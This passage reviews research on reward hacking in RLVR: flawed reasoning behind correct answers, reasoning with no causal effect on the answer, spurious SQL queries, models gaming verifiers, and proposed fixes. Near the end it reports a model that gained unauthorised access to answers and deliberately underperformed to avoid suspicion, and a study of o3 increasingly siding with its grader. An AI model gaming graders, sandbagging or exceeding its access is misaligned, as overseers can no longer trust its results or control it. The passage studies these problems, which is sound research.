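Researchers dispute what RLVR teaches. Earlier research gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any answer was right. With enough attempts, models without RLVR training caught up with trained ones, which suggested that the training only made existing abilities easier to use. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, using a smaller language model to judge the reasoning. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its untrained version up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was smaller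 on two easier tests and absent on one that contained many physics problems.

When they repeated the training themselves, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, a substantial share of its solutions still contained flaws. The reward could do little more to improve its solutions to those questions, because nearly every attempt already earned it.

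### Right answers that skip the hard part

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found a much larger gap between correct answers and sound reasoning. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on final answers and gave it 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. It solved about 58% of the problems correctly, but only 26.7% with sound reasoning.

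The most common flaw was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. In other cases, a wrong method gave the right answer by coincidence, as a spurious program does. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4. In a *miracle step*, the right result appears after working that does not lead to it.

To investigate miracle steps, Mang and colleagues asked the model for answers without any reasoning and collected the 64 most probable. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They take this as a sign that the model had memorised some answers in pretraining, although the evidence is only correlational. If so, rewarding the final answer reinforces recalling it from memory.

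Mang and colleagues also tested leading models from 2025 on 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning led to 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than usual because of how they chose the problems.

An outcome reward also treats all the steps in a solution alike, even though a solution can mix right and wrong steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and that 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right.

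### Reasoning that the answer doesn't need

The evidence is less encouraging on whether models use the reasoning they write. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning off after each token and made it answer at once. If *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability of its final answer after *k* of the *T* tokens, the *causal importance* of the reasoning is:

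CIR = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> JS(*p*<sub>*k*</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>*T*</sub>)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. If the model's answer is fixed before the reasoning starts, every *p*<sub>*k*</sub> equals *p*<sub>*T*</sub> and the score is 0. A second measure, *sufficiency*, tests whether another model can get the same answer from the reasoning with and without the question.

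Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks with outcome rewards. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On the tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

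These findings are compatible with Wen and colleagues' results. AIME problems are hard to solve without writing out intermediate steps, while a small model can learn many of Yu and colleagues' tasks without them. The two groups also measured different properties. Wen and colleagues measured whether the reasoning was correct, and Yu and colleagues measured whether it affected the answer. Reasoning can be correct and still have no effect on the answer.

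Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise both measures. One was to train on a small set of good worked solutions before RLVR. The other was to add rewards for the measures themselves, which left accuracy about the same. Rewarding causal importance has a similar purpose to removing the direct-answer module from a neural module network, since both make it harder for the model to produce an answer without using the intermediate steps.

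### Queries that return the right result

SQL queries are easier to check than written reasoning, because a computer can run them on other data. When Zhu and colleagues ran Kimi-K2.6's rewarded queries on other data, about a third differed in meaning from the expert's queries, and that share did not fall during training.

*Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why more training may not help. For each kind of error, it compares the average reward of queries that contain the error with the average reward of those that don't. If the averages are equal, policy gradient does not systematically remove the error. With a binary reward, this difference is the same α − β as in Wen and colleagues' theorem, and the two papers describe opposite extremes of it.

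Some of the errors they discuss don't change the query's meaning. For "How many female students are enrolled?", a query might include an unnecessary table of courses and still return the right count, only more slowly. Other errors produce spurious programs, such as a query that uses the wrong column but returns the right answer because that column happens to hold the right value.

A simulation tested the argument with two independent kinds of error. When errors in joining tables never changed the result, their rate was still 20% after 2,000 training steps, while the rate of visible filter errors had fallen from 30% to 0.4%. When 30% of the joining errors changed the result, training removed joining errors, but slowly. Their rate after 500 steps was 5.4%, compared with 2.1% when the reward also included a direct check for errors. The simulated system consists of only two error rates, so it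 can't reproduce how a real parser's search can make spurious programs more common.

The model also earns rewards for repeating errors in the expert's queries. When Zhu and colleagues tested a model trained on uncorrected data, it removed duplicates correctly in only five of 30 problems that required it.

The final model, trained on corrected data with a stricter reward, scored 93.8% on a fully corrected set of BIRD questions, slightly above the 92.96% that people scored on BIRD's own test set. The evaluation compares query results on one database, so some answers counted as right may still come from wrong queries.

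### Old remedies in new forms

The most direct remedy is to test each output on more cases, as Pasupat and Liang did with altered tables. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies this idea to the program that assigns rewards. If that program runs only a few visible tests, it can reward code that doesn't perform the task correctly. The paper therefore proposes *fuzzing* the reward program before training, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to find the ones it wrongly accepts.

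*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies tasks in which a model has to infer a general rule from examples. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, often stopped inferring rules and instead produced outputs that only passed the check. The researchers also checked these outputs on *isomorphic* tasks, which have the same logical structure, and the shortcuts failed where a real rule would still work. Using this stricter check during training eliminated the shortcuts.

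It would not detect every spurious program, just as renaming Thailand in the athletics table would not reveal a wrong reading of "last". Detecting a wrong rule that fits every example requires cases with a different structure.

Another remedy is to grade the steps, much as Subramanian and colleagues trained modules on labelled intermediate outputs. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric (a list of criteria) for each problem, and trained a small model to score solutions against it. Using these scores as the reward raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved by sound reasoning within 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 in their sample, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were more detailed. Gemini also judged the final solutions, but a comparison with human judgements found no bias towards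 the new model.

Rubrics meant to catch flawed reasoning behind correct answers can have the same weakness as outcome rewards. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* used GPT-5 to write criteria by comparing good solutions with bad ones, but classified the solutions by whether the final answer was right. A flawed solution with the right answer would therefore count as a good example.

Zhu and colleagues used a simpler check on the process. Questions in BIRD come with notes, such as one that defines "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but the model they trained sometimes ignored the notes and used its own threshold. They began to deduct points if the model didn't turn each note into a requirement and check the finished query against it. Ignored notes accounted for 8 of 33 failures before the change and 1 of 23 after it. Dasigi and colleagues' coverage cost similarly penalised omissions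 by counting the words of a question that a program left out.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) trains a model without labelled answers by rewarding agreement between its answers to a question and to a rephrased version. Gupta and colleagues had similarly used related questions, rewarding parsers for interpreting a shared phrase the same way. Agreement can be misleading here too. In one example, a model rewarded for matching the majority of its own attempts settled on the wrong answer 0. Rephrasing makes such a collapse harder, but it leaves the numbers in a problem unchanged, so a method that works only for those numbers can still earn the reward.

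### Accidental success and reward hacking

Agarwal and colleagues warned that rewards which don't distinguish purposeful from accidental success may lead to reward hacking and harmful behaviour in real use. Comparing spurious programs to reward hacking makes sense as long as the success is accidental. A parser that reads "yellow hat" as "red shirt" has no representation of the process that scores it. It found a program that returned the right answer, and training made that program more likely.

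A language model can also learn about its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, and choose what to write accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported from its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the right answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To reason this way, the model needed some idea of who might check and what they would think.

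Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents state that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents state the reverse. They then give both copies a task that the models can complete only by breaking a promise.

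They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader, though the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, behaviour changed much less over training. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

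A parser with a spurious program would not change its behavior under this test, because it has no beliefs about a grader. It would return the wrong answer on an altered table, while a reward-seeking model could still answer correctly, since the grader rewards the right answer there too. More varied data can therefore remove the coincidences that let spurious programs earn reward, but this doesn't discourage reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that, in training generally, a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns the same reward as one with the goals its developers intended.

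The parser experiments support the narrower conclusion that when several methods earn the same reward, the one a system learns depends on which methods it was already likely to use, which ones its search finds and which examples it is trained on. The measurements of flawed reasoning suggest that this also applies to language models. But the parser experiments provide no evidence about whether a system will learn to represent its grader or act on what it predicts the grader will reward.

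Zhu and colleagues changed the conditions in questions whose right answer was an empty table, because a trivial query that always returns nothing would earn the full reward. A model could find that query by chance, or write it because it has inferred that the grader compares only results, and the output alone doesn't always show which happened.
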